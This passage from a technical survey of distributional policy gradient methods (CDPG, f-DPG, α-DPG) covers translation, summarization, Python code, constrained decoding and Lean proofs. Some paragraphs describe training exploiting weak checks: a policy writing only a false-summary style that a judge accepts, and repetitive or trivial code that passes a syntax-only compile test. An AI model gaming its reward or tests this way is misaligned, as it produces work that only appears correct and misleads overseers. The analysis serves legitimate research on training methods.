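The filter adds 1.3 points over a random sample. Liao and Melero emphasize the 11.2-point gain from the first mixture to the all-hard one, but the random sample is the fairer comparison because nobody would train on easy examples only. They note that the filter would help more in a collection with fewer hard examples. The largest gain from easy to hard examples, 15.7 points, was on translation into Russian, which the terminology data did not include. This suggests that the model learned to consult the dictionary and did not just memorize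 terms.

CDPG has a similar built-in preference for prompts that the base model sometimes fails. If the base model always passes on a prompt, Z_c is 1, the target equals the base model, and the average update on the first step is zero, so only prompts with some failures can contribute to training. Liao and Melero, however, train on finished translations, many written by a larger model, so a hard example comes with a correct answer. CDPG has to sample correct answers itself, and it often finds none for very hard prompts, so those prompts contribute nothing.

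Their 2025 system had used reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward for both correct terms and quality. On that year's test set, the new system got 94.0% of terms right, up from 91.3%, and scored 69.4 on chrF, a related measure of overlap, up from 67.3. This shows that a team could do without reinforcement learning here, but not that supervised training is better, because the two systems also differed in their other training data. The leading systems of 2025 were still ahead. *It Takes Two* (2025) describes one that got 98.2% of terms right by combining a translation model fine-tuned on synthetic data with a large language model that edits the result.

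Editing a translation to improve its quality can make its terms less accurate. In the 2026 dictionary, "boot lid" and "trunk lid" have the same Polish translation, so "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" has to become the Polish for "both the boot lid and the boot lid". When Liao and Melero had their model revise its drafts, it sensibly varied the wording, which raised the score on an automatic quality metric but lowered the term score. They then accepted an edit only if it raised the quality score without lowering the share of correct terms. A yes/no constraint in CDPG would also put the terms first and leave the rest of the Polish wording to the base model.

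However, a constraint that requires every term to be correct would work poorly on long documents. The longer training documents in Liao and Melero's data have a median of 83 dictionary entries. If a model gets each term right 94.2% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all 83 right in 0.7% of documents, which is close to T5-small's starting rate on the digit constraint. Errors within a document are probably not independent, which would raise the figure, but the constraint would still reject most of the output of a very good system. Working on short passages avoids this problem, as does a graded reward for the share of correct terms.

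Smaller languages are further behind. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on translating scientific texts from English to Turkish. The organizers' summary, *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (GGLab, 2026), reports that a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, the best baseline, at correcting translations with a glossary. But models remained well behind human experts in following expert terminology.

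### Checking summaries beyond names

Better tests for summaries existed before CDPG. Korbak and colleagues mention two earlier uses of a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Pasunuru and Bansal used such a classifier as a reward for reinforcement learning in 2018, and Falke and colleagues used one to rank candidate summaries in 2019. Researchers now commonly split a summary into separate claims and check, often with a large language model, whether the article supports each one.

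Such a judge could replace the entity test in CDPG without changing the algorithm. It would have a good chance of catching the reversed football score, and it would not reject a summary for writing "US". The main drawback is the amount of computation. A run like the one on T5-small needs about a million verdicts, which takes very little computation for a program that looks for names but a lot for a large model that reads a whole article each time.

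The target would also include some of the judge's mistakes, but only to a limited extent. Suppose 40% of the base model's summaries contain a false claim, and the judge accepts every accurate summary and one in ten false ones. The target then has 4 false summaries for every 60 accurate ones, so about 6% are false. REINFORCE has no such limit, because if the judge reliably accepts some style of false summary, a policy that writes only in that style gets the full reward.

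## Results on generating Python code

Korbak and colleagues also used CDPG to fine-tune a small model, the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, to write better Python functions. GPT-Neo is an open model whose training data included 85 GiB of GitHub code. Each prompt was a function's signature, the line that gives its name and arguments, and the model wrote the body. The signatures came from Python150, a dataset of code from GitHub. One experiment required the function to compile, and the other required it to follow PEP8, Python's style guide, without any violations.

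### What the tests check

The compile test joins the signature to the body, removes anything after the end of the function, and passes the result to a routine in Python's standard library. The constraint b(x,c) is 1 if the routine returns a compiled code object and 0 if it raises an error or finds the text incomplete, as with a bare signature or a comment with unclosed quotation marks. The paper's main text reverses this rule by mistake, giving b = 1 when Python raises an exception, but the appendix and the printed samples follow the correct rule.

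The test checks only syntax, because Python does not run a function's body when it compiles the function. One passing sample is a method, `__iter__`, whose whole body is `self.__iter__()`, so it would call itself until Python stopped it with an error. Another passing sample stores the value of a variable, `screen`, that it never defines.

The style test seems to make some prompts impossible to satisfy. It checks the signature along with the body, and the paper prints one signature as `def __init__(self,* args,** kwargs)`. PEP8 requires a space after each comma, so no body can pass and Z_c is zero for this prompt. All 15 functions printed for it fail, regardless of model. If the whole dataset has this spacing, every prompt with two or more arguments is impossible to satisfy, and only prompts with fewer arguments contribute to training.

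### Better functions of the same size

CDPG raised the share of functions that compile from about 40% to about 65%. Korbak and colleagues scored ordinary samples here, not the beam search outputs they used for translation, so 40% directly estimates the average Z_c. Because about 35% of its functions still fail to compile, the trained model is at least 0.43 nats from its targets on average, compared with at least 0.92 for the base model. The learning rate was about 70 times lower than for T5-small, so the model may just have needed more training.

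In the style experiment, the base model averaged about four violations per function, and CDPG lowered that number. CDPG also raised the share of functions that compile, because many style violations are also compile errors. In both experiments, it reduced the most common kinds of error.

The functions kept about the same length and about the same number of nodes in their syntax trees, the structures of statements and expressions that Python builds when it reads code. The node count measures how complex a function is regardless of how long its names are. The constant-Z version also preserved both statistics, and only these two methods moved toward the target distributions.

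### Two ways to pass with bad code

Training with REINFORCE made the model write shorter functions, which have fewer places for errors. If each line has an independent 10% chance of an error, a one-line body compiles 90% of the time and a nine-line body 39% of the time. The target distribution also favors short functions for this reason, but only mildly. If the base model wrote one-line and nine-line bodies equally often, the target would contain 70% one-line bodies and 30% nine-line bodies. The REINFORCE objective does not reward the model for keeping that 30%.

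The KL-penalized method had barely changed the base model in translation and summarization, but in code generation it produced severe repetition. Several of its functions consist of a single name, such as `self.items_items_items_items`, that keeps repeating until the 128-token limit. This made the functions longer but reduced their node counts, because a name counts as one item however long it is. The repetition also helps the functions pass the compile test, because a name remains valid wherever the limit cuts it off.

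The penalty probably did little to prevent this. Once a text has repeated a word several times, a language model usually gives another repetition a high probability, so continuing the loop adds little divergence from the base model. The penalty schedule may have made the repetition worse. It steered the policy toward a divergence of 6 nats, close to the 5.1 that the digit constraint required. Matching a target with a 40% pass rate takes only 0.92 nats, so the schedule relaxed the penalty until the policy had moved much further than it needed to.

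### Why one constant was nearly enough

The constant-Z version came much closer to CDPG on code than on summarization, especially in the compile experiment. Korbak and colleagues explain this by how much Z_c varies between prompts, which they measure as

std(Z_c) / avg(Z_c).

Using a constant Z multiplies each prompt's weight by Z_c/Z. If Z is the average of Z_c, these multipliers average 1, and their standard deviation is the ratio of the standard deviation of Z_c to its mean. Two prompts with pass rates of 0.30 and 0.50 have multipliers of 0.75 and 1.25, and a ratio of 0.25. For the sisters and the page reference, the ratio is 0.71. If the ratio were zero, the two methods would differ only by noise in the estimates.

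The ratio cannot exceed √((1 − m)/m), where m is the average pass rate, so a higher average lowers the limit. The ratio reaches this limit when every prompt's pass rate is either 0 or 100%. The limit is 1.22 for the compile test, which has an average pass rate of 40%, and almost 13 for the digit test, which has an average of 0.6%. Korbak and colleagues measured the ratio for summarization and the two code tasks but not for translation, where the constant-Z version also did badly.

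The paper's explanation fits the theory, though a comparison of three tasks is weak evidence for it. The summarization and code experiments also differed in base model, learning rate and number of samples per prompt.

Pass rates on simple Python have since become higher and more even. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports on a model that answered 421 programming questions 128 times each. It never made a syntax error on 363 of them, and it never failed more than half the time on any question. Those figures keep the ratio below 0.19, so a constant Z would do very little harm, though there would also be little left to train. Two fine-tuned versions of the model failed more often, and bracket errors made up over 98% of their failures.

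### The earlier version without prompts

In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) had already applied DPG to generating Python functions without prompts. They trained a 117-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture only on compilable functions from the same dataset. Even so, just 56% of the functions it generated compiled, which gives Z = 0.56.

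DPG raised the compile rate and kept the model's diversity, though the functions became slightly shorter and less complex. REINFORCE raised the rate faster, but most of its functions had a single line. As in the "very positive" experiment, the variant with P(x) as its reward collapsed, here onto a short function called `set_OwnerId`.

DPG also slightly improved the model's predictions of real functions it had not seen in training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the compile test supplies a training signal that ordinary language modeling misses. Some improvement is inevitable because of how the target is defined. All the held-out functions compile, so each is 1/0.56, or about 1.8, times as probable under the target as under the base model. For a 60-token function, this lowers perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error, by about 1%.

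The same paper names the lack of prompts as a limitation, because Z would depend on the prompt. But the unprompted target already contains the right answer for each signature. Treat the signature c and the body x as one text, with probability a(c)·a(x|c) under the base model. The target is then

p(c,x) = a(c) a(x|c) b(x,c) / Z,

and dividing by the total for a given signature, a(c)·Z_c/Z, leaves a(x|c)·b(x,c)/Z_c, which is p_c(x). A model that matched the unprompted target perfectly would therefore also complete any signature correctly.

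Adding prompts changes which signatures the training emphasizes. Without prompts, filtering the signature and body together makes signatures whose bodies rarely compile less common, so an imperfect model can raise its compile rate by generating more functions with easy signatures. In CDPG, the prompts supply the signatures, so raising the compile rate requires better bodies.

### Masking one token at a time

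Because programming languages have formal grammars, a program can enforce syntax while the model generates code. Before each token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest. This method, called constrained decoding or masking, requires no training, and every output it finishes is valid, whereas 35% of CDPG's functions still failed. Korbak and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

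The drawback is that masking samples from a different distribution than p_c. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give an example in which a programmer wants the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the machine learning library PyTorch. The function `matrix_rank` no longer exists under that name, and its replacement is `linalg.matrix_rank`. A simplified version with three possible completions and rounded, invented probabilities looks like this:

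| Completion x | a(x\|c) | b(x,c) | p_c(x) | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| matrix_power | 0.01 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.61 |
| linalg.matrix_rank | 0.39 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.39 |

The first token is "matrix" with probability 0.61. The mask allows it because `matrix_power` is a real function. At the next step the mask blocks "rank", leaving only "power". All the probability of the obsolete name therefore goes to `matrix_power`, which does something else. In the real example, masking raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%, but raised that of the correct function only from 19.21% to 20.12%.

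In general, let S_t be the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens at step t. Masking produces a valid output x with probability

q(x|c) = a(x|c) / (S_1 · S_2 · S_3 · …).

The target divides the probability of every valid output by the same Z_c, but masking uses a divisor that depends on the path. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that masking is still optimal one token at a time. Among all distributions over the allowed next tokens, the masked one has the smallest KL divergence from the model's own distribution, equal to −log S_t. This is the earlier argument about −log Z_c applied to a single step. However, making the best choice at each step does not produce the best distribution over whole outputs.

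The formula also bounds the error. Because no S_t exceeds 1, masking never makes a valid output less likely than it was under the base model. The masked model's forward KL from the target is therefore at most −log Z_c, which is the base model's forward KL. In the example it is 0.81 nats, not much better than the base model's 0.92. If the base model passes 98% of the time, it cannot exceed about 0.02 nats.

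To sample from p_c exactly, one would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the base model produces a valid output after that token. That chance is 1.6% after "matrix" and 100% after "linalg", and weighting by it restores the right proportions. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model on 1,000 ordinary outputs per grammar to estimate this chance from the candidate token and the state of the program that tracks the grammar. On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, a simple version reduced the average divergence from the target to 0.04, compared with 0.16 under masking, and ran slightly faster than masking. On database queries, it beat masking in three cases out of four.

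Li and colleagues let the generator go back and choose a different token when it finds that most of a branch is forbidden. They tested this on cases designed to provoke the problem, using function names that had moved between versions of TensorFlow, another machine learning library. With the newer version, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder gave the right name 7% of the time on its own, 18% with masking and 55% with backtracking. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the same model solved 65.4% on its own, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with backtracking, so the distortion also affects ordinary code, but much less.

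### When the mask forbids correct programs

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that only 6% of the compile errors in generated TypeScript were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects text. An ordinary compiler cannot supply the mask because it checks finished programs, while masking requires checking whether an unfinished program can still become valid. The paper introduces a checker that searches for a chain of operations leading from the type of the current expression to the required type.

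Masking with this checker removed 75% of compile errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, a similar set of exercises. The number of correct programs rose by about 3.5%. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker with the same six models and found that it usually made programs worse. These are two of their results on HumanEval:

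| Model | Compiles, no mask | Compiles, mask | Correct, no mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 90.7% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

Mündler and colleagues applied the mask only when regenerating programs that had failed to compile without it, while Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program from the first token. The checker does not support all of TypeScript, so it also blocks some valid programs. It rejected 982 of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without the mask.

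One of these calls a function, `isPalindrome`, that the program defines further down, which the language allows but the checker does not. Under the mask, the model had already written "is" and had to complete it with an existing name, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests for something unrelated. In other cases it repeated itself until it ran out of time. The upper limit of −log Z_c no longer applies, because the mask gives some valid programs a probability of zero.

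CDPG avoids this problem because it only needs to check finished programs and can use the real compiler. The methods can also be combined. Biagiola and colleagues used GRPO to train the models to write programs that the partial checker accepts, which raised Qwen's score under the mask by 5.3 points. The same training lowered Gemma's share of correct programs without the mask by 3.7 points, because the reward did not depend on whether a program did what it was supposed to do. CDPG with the same checker would have a fixed target that keeps the base model's relative probabilities for accepted programs. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead leaves the mask on during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to write well under it.

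### How often newer models fail to compile

Ordinary language models now make almost no syntax errors in simple Python. *BYOD* (2026) checked 250 answers from a Llama model to HumanEval and MBPP exercises and found no syntax errors. A version of the model converted to diffusion, which generates many tokens in parallel, made syntax errors in 28% of its HumanEval answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports syntax or type errors in 27% of GPT-4's attempts to write annotations for formally verifying programs, and in 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts.

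Failures remain common in stricter or less familiar settings. *PROBE* (2026) finds more failures in C, C++ and especially Rust. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026), models wrote programs that detect mistakes in Android code. 55–63% of first attempts by Claude and Gemini compiled, compared with about 25% for the open models Kimi and Qwen. *CangjieBench* (2026) reports that weaker models fail in Cangjie, a language with little training data, mostly because they write the syntax of other languages.

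*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports the lowest rate, with 56 of 240 programs compiling. The three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder, did about equally well overall, but their success varied widely across tasks. All 18 of GPT-4o's successes were on one of the two algorithms tested. A constant Z would work poorly for such a task because training would concentrate on the algorithm the model can already handle.

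Strong models also fail in different ways on large projects. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where models upgrade existing software to a new version, build errors caused 5 of Claude Opus 4.7's 136 failures and 116 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 303.

Some low compile rates are due more to the test than to the model. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (Nepal et al., 2026) traced about 64% of compile failures in generated C code to missing project files and other setup faults. The share was nearly the same for models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. If such a test were used as a constraint, Z_c would be near zero for many prompts, however good the model was.

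A program that compiles can still be wrong. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four other models on programs for industrial controllers. About 8.7% of the results failed to compile or build, while 12.4% ran to the end but did the wrong thing.

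## The choice of divergence, and results on theorem proving

CDPG lowers the forward KL, one of many divergences that measure how far a policy is from its target. Every divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so they all have the same best solution if the policy can match p_c exactly. If it cannot, different divergences have different best solutions, and the choice affects what kind of mistakes the trained model makes.

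Dymetman shows this with a tiny example. Outputs are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string passes if its first and last symbols match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each symbol from the previous one alone, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the last. It can produce varied strings and fail often, or produce 000 every time and always pass.

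| Training objective | Pass rate | Forward KL from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest forward KL | 39% | 1.0 |
| Highest KL-penalized reward, β = 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 6.3 |

Minimizing the forward KL keeps the variety but raises the pass rate only four points above the base model's. Maximizing the penalized reward, which is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the graded target, produces 000 in 99.6% of outputs.

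### One gradient for a family of divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derived a training rule, f-DPG, that works for a whole family of divergences. Each member of the family comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For a yes/no target,

D_f(π‖p_c) = Σ p_c(x) f( π(x|c)/p_c(x) ) + f′(∞) · (probability that π fails).

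The sum covers the outputs that have nonzero probability under the target. The constant f′(∞), the limit of the slope of f as its argument grows, sets the penalty for outputs that have zero probability under the target. The forward KL corresponds to f(t) = −log t, and the reverse KL to f(t) = t log t.

For an output in the target, the derivative of p_c(x) f(π(x|c)/p_c(x)) is f′(π(x|c)/p_c(x)) · ∇π(x|c), and ∇π equals π·∇log π. A failing output adds f′(∞) · π(x|c) · ∇log π(x|c). The total is an average over samples from the policy:

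∇D_f(π‖p_c) = average over x from π(·|c) of [ f′(π(x|c)/p_c(x)) · ∇log π(x|c) ].

The ratio is infinite for failing outputs, so f′ takes the value f′(∞). With many prompts, the loss is the average of D_f over prompts, and its gradient is the average of the per-prompt gradients, as in CDPG.

Training moves against the gradient, so −f′ replaces the reward. It depends only on w = p_c(x)/π(x|c), the weight that CDPG uses. The table gives this signal for the three translations of the half-trained policy, and for an output that a policy produces a thousand times too rarely. Adding a constant to every signal does not change the average update, so the table uses constants that make the signal zero at w = 1.

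| Divergence | Signal | w = 0 (fails) | w = 1.33 | w = 8 | w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w − 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 7 | 999 |
| Reverse KL | log w | −∞ | 0.29 | 2.08 | 6.91 |
| Total variation | ±0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + w)/2) | −0.69 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 6.22 |

The forward KL signal grows in proportion to w, which pushes the policy to cover the whole target but also makes the updates noisy, as in DPG.

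The reverse KL has the opposite problem. It is infinite for a yes/no target, which gives failing outputs zero probability, so experiments with the reverse KL use the graded target. The signal for a failing output is then finite but can be strongly negative, so the policy has much more to gain from avoiding failures than from finding passing outputs that it neglects.

With total variation, the signal depends only on whether the policy writes an output too often or too rarely. Outliers do no harm, but near the target, tiny differences keep flipping the signal between 0.5 and −0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. Its signal grows slowly for neglected outputs and never falls below −0.69 for failing ones.

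### Results with Jensen–Shannon

Go and colleagues found that training on a divergence usually didn't give the best result on that same divergence. They trained GPT-2 to use one of four words, from "amazing", which appears in about one text in a thousand, to "Wikileaks", which appears in about eight in a million. Forward KL training did worst on every divergence they measured, including forward KL. On average, 45% of its outputs contained the word, compared with 66% after Jensen–Shannon training. They had tuned the training settings for forward KL and reused them for the other divergences, so the comparison if anything favored forward KL.

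To separate the effect of the training process from that of the optimum, they chose a target that the policy could match exactly. They started from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on movie reviews and trained it to imitate the original GPT-2. Training with forward KL was slow, and the total variation distance grew. Training with reverse KL lost much of the model's variety at first, then recovered it and converged to the target. Since all divergences have the same optimum here, forward KL's slow progress must come from training, most likely from its noisy signal. In a separate test with the word "amazing", larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse than the other divergences.

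When GPT-2 was trained to write text with positive sentiment, reverse KL gave the most positive and least varied text. The other three divergences lowered every distance to the target, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The differences between methods persisted as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Go and colleagues also reran the factual summarization task with T5-small. Jensen–Shannon training came closer to the targets than the forward KL training used in the original experiment. Summaries named more entities and their ROUGE scores rose, and training again used no reference summaries. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison on Python functions with GPT-Neo. More functions compiled, style violations became less frequent, and Jensen–Shannon training again came closer to the targets.

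These models are small, and a better way to reduce noise might make forward KL competitive. Still, given these results, Jensen–Shannon is a sensible default for a CDPG-style run, since switching to it changes only one line of the update.

### Interpolating between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues wanted to adjust the balance between precision and variety continuously. Their method, α-DPG, is f-DPG with

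f_α(t) = ( t^α − αt − (1 − α) ) / ( α(α − 1) ), for α between 0 and 1.

The slope of this function is (t^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1). Here t = π(x|c)/p_c(x) = 1/w, so the training signal −f′ is

( w^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α).

At α = 0 this is w − 1, the forward KL signal. As α approaches 1 it tends to log w, the reverse KL signal, for any passing output. In practice Kruszewski and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − α), which only rescales the learning rate, and cap the result:

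signal = min( w^(1−α) − 1, 10 ).

They then subtract the average signal of the other samples for the same prompt, which reduces noise.

For the half-trained policy, the signals are:

| Output x | w | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Les deux sœurs sont parties | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Les 2 sœurs sont parties | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Les 2 sœurs s'en sont allées | 8 | 7 | 1.83 | 0.23 | 0.002 |

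At α = 0.999, both passing translations have a signal of almost exactly 0 and the failing one has −1. Adding 1 to every signal gives the REINFORCE reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The signal still favors the neglected translation, but by too little to matter.

The divergence itself shows the same shift. With V and π⁺ again standing for the policy's pass rate and its distribution over passing outputs, Kruszewski and colleagues prove that

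D_α(π‖p_c) = (1 − V^α)/(α(1 − α)) + V^α · D_α(π⁺‖p_c).

At α = 0 this is the earlier split of the forward KL into failures and wrong proportions. For the half-trained policy, the two terms are:

| α | Failures | Wrong proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 5.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 50.2 | 0.11 |

As α approaches 1, the failure term grows without bound while the other term stays finite, so lowering the divergence amounts to raising the pass rate.

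The parameter α also changes the balance between prompts. On the first step every passing output has w = 1/Z_c, and a prompt's total weight is Z_c^α. At α = 0 the sisters and the page reference count equally. At α = 0.5 the page reference counts about 2.4 times as much, and near α = 1 it counts almost six times as much, as in REINFORCE. A low α could therefore help coverage in two ways, by protecting rare outputs within a prompt and by giving more weight to hard prompts.

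The cap of 10 matters mostly at low α. At α = 0 it applies to weights above 11, at α = 0.5 to weights above 121, and at α = 0.9 only to weights above 25 billion. Kruszewski and colleagues say that training without the cap is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. This is puzzling because their four-sample estimate of Z_c already keeps every weight at 4 or below, so the cap should never apply.

### Proving theorems in Lean

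Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. It suits this kind of training because it checks proofs automatically and accepts any valid one. Varied attempts are also useful, because someone trying to prove a hard theorem can run the model hundreds of times and needs only one proof to pass.

Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 problems from the Lean Workbook collection, holding out 200 for testing. Training took 200 steps, about three passes through the training set, with four sampled proofs per problem.

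After training, each model wrote 256 proofs of every test problem. These are the main results:

| Method | Success in 1 try | Success in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
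| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO made single attempts much more reliable but lost coverage, and the base model overtook it at around 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, α-DPG beat the base model for any number of attempts. Raising α increased precision but reduced coverage, and at 0.999 the results were close to GRPO's, as the theory predicts.

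Each of the 200 test problems counts for half a percentage point of coverage, so the differences are small. The base model solved 173 problems at least once, GRPO solved 162, and α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved 177. Coverage fell by nine problems between α = 0.96 and 0.97, which is probably mostly noise. The 15-problem lead of α = 0.25 over GRPO is more convincing than its four-problem lead over the base model.

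Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual problems. GRPO and α = 0.999 turned many medium problems into easy ones, but many hard problems became unsolvable (all 256 attempts failed). GRPO's total of solved problems fell by 11, so at least that many must have become unsolvable. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable, but fewer became easy than with GRPO or α = 0.999. Some losses would occur by chance even without training. If the base model proves a theorem once in 256 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that another 256 attempts will all fail.

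The proofs themselves also became less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the entropy of the models' choices among known lemmas, which was 4.14 nats for the base model, 3.87 for α = 0.25 and 2.60 for GRPO. They also compared 16 proofs of one theorem from each model, and the GRPO model's were all the same.

The experiment covers one base model and one task, a limit that Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage over simpler remedies is also modest. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs is about as good as α = 0.9, and GRPO with a strong KL penalty comes within a point or two of α = 0 on both measures.

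### The dispute over lost diversity

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. Several other papers reach the same conclusion. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) identifies the reverse KL penalty as a primary cause and replaces it with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. On mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this beat GRPO whether the models had one attempt or many. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss to the reverse KL. It approximates the forward KL within each group of sampled answers, but uses a squared error because the true forward KL gradient can grow without bound.

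The Lean results fit this explanation less well than they first appear to. GRPO ran there without a KL penalty, so it was not minimizing a reverse KL to any target. The GRPO run with β = 0.1 was. For a theorem that the base model proves 55% of the time, the graded target at that β fails about four times in 100,000, so it is practically the same target as in α-DPG. That run kept its coverage, but its single-try success rate of 60.7% was still far from the target, so it doesn't show where minimizing the reverse KL would eventually lead. It suggests, though, that removing the penalty did more damage in this experiment than the direction of the divergence did.

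In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to the target distribution. Under the graded target, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, if one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is about 22,000 times what it was under the base model. Answers with the same reward keep their base-model ratio at any β, so a rare one stays rare relative to the others. They therefore raise the reward of good answers that have low probability under the base model, which gives all good answers similar probabilities under the new target. This change improved diversity with either direction of KL, while both directions failed without it.

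Part of this disagreement is about what diversity means. For Kruszewski and colleagues, a model is diverse enough if it keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues want good answers to be about equally likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same goal, and shifts the training signal toward correct answers that the model rarely gives. If one proof makes up 99.9% of the base model's correct answers to a problem, it also has 99.9% of the probability in the filtered target, and whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. However, a concentrated target cannot explain why models trained with GRPO stopped solving some problems, because a model that matched p_c would solve every problem with Z_c above zero on the first try.

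A forward KL penalty also differs from minimizing the forward KL to the filtered target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can collapse onto one strategy even with a forward KL penalty. Suppose the base model uses two proof strategies equally often, one succeeding 60% of the time and the other 55%, and training can change how often it uses each but not how well they work. With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.001, the best policy uses the weaker strategy about 1% of the time. With a reverse KL penalty of the same strength, it practically never does. Minimizing the forward KL to p_c would make it use the weaker strategy 48% of the time, matching that strategy's share of the base model's successes. In this example, the direction of the KL has some effect, but making the filtered base model the target has a much larger one.

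In a controlled comparison, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested penalties based on entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, with five random seeds and a range of strengths for each. Each penalty either reduced correctness or let the policy drift from the base model's proportions among correct answers. The paper's own penalty, KL(p_c‖π⁺), did better on both counts. It is the forward KL restricted to passing outputs, which is the part of CDPG's loss that REINFORCE lacks. This result also supports using the filtered base model as the standard for variety, but not the idea that any forward KL works.

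More variety does not always help. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required.

Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to reinforcement learning itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward drives the collapse and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. To prevent the collapse, it divides the reward by the probability of the outcome, much as DPG divides by π(x|c). *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the loss of diversity to two biases. Correct answers that already have high probability under the base model are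 sampled more often, and training reinforces them more strongly.

Training length may also matter. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), most updates in a standard run come after the model has stopped learning to solve new problems, but they continue to narrow the policy. Success on held-out problems largely levels off after the first few epochs, while success on the training problems keeps rising. If this account is right, stopping earlier would preserve some coverage whichever divergence is used.

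*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made answers less varied even on questions the model had not solved. The model had no correct answers to reinforce on those questions, so the loss of variety must have spread from other questions through the shared parameters. The paper also notes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL to its training data, not to the filtered base model, so a forward KL preserves variety only if the target distribution is varied.

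These explanations are compatible, and the divergence could affect both where training ends and the path it takes. Dymetman gives evidence that the path matters. When he let the policy in the three-symbol example look back at the first symbol, it could match the target exactly, but training with a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β avoided much of the collapse. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a similar test for large models, in which α starts low and rises during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path would be at least partly responsible. They left that experiment to future work.

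## Learning, calculating or cancelling the partition function

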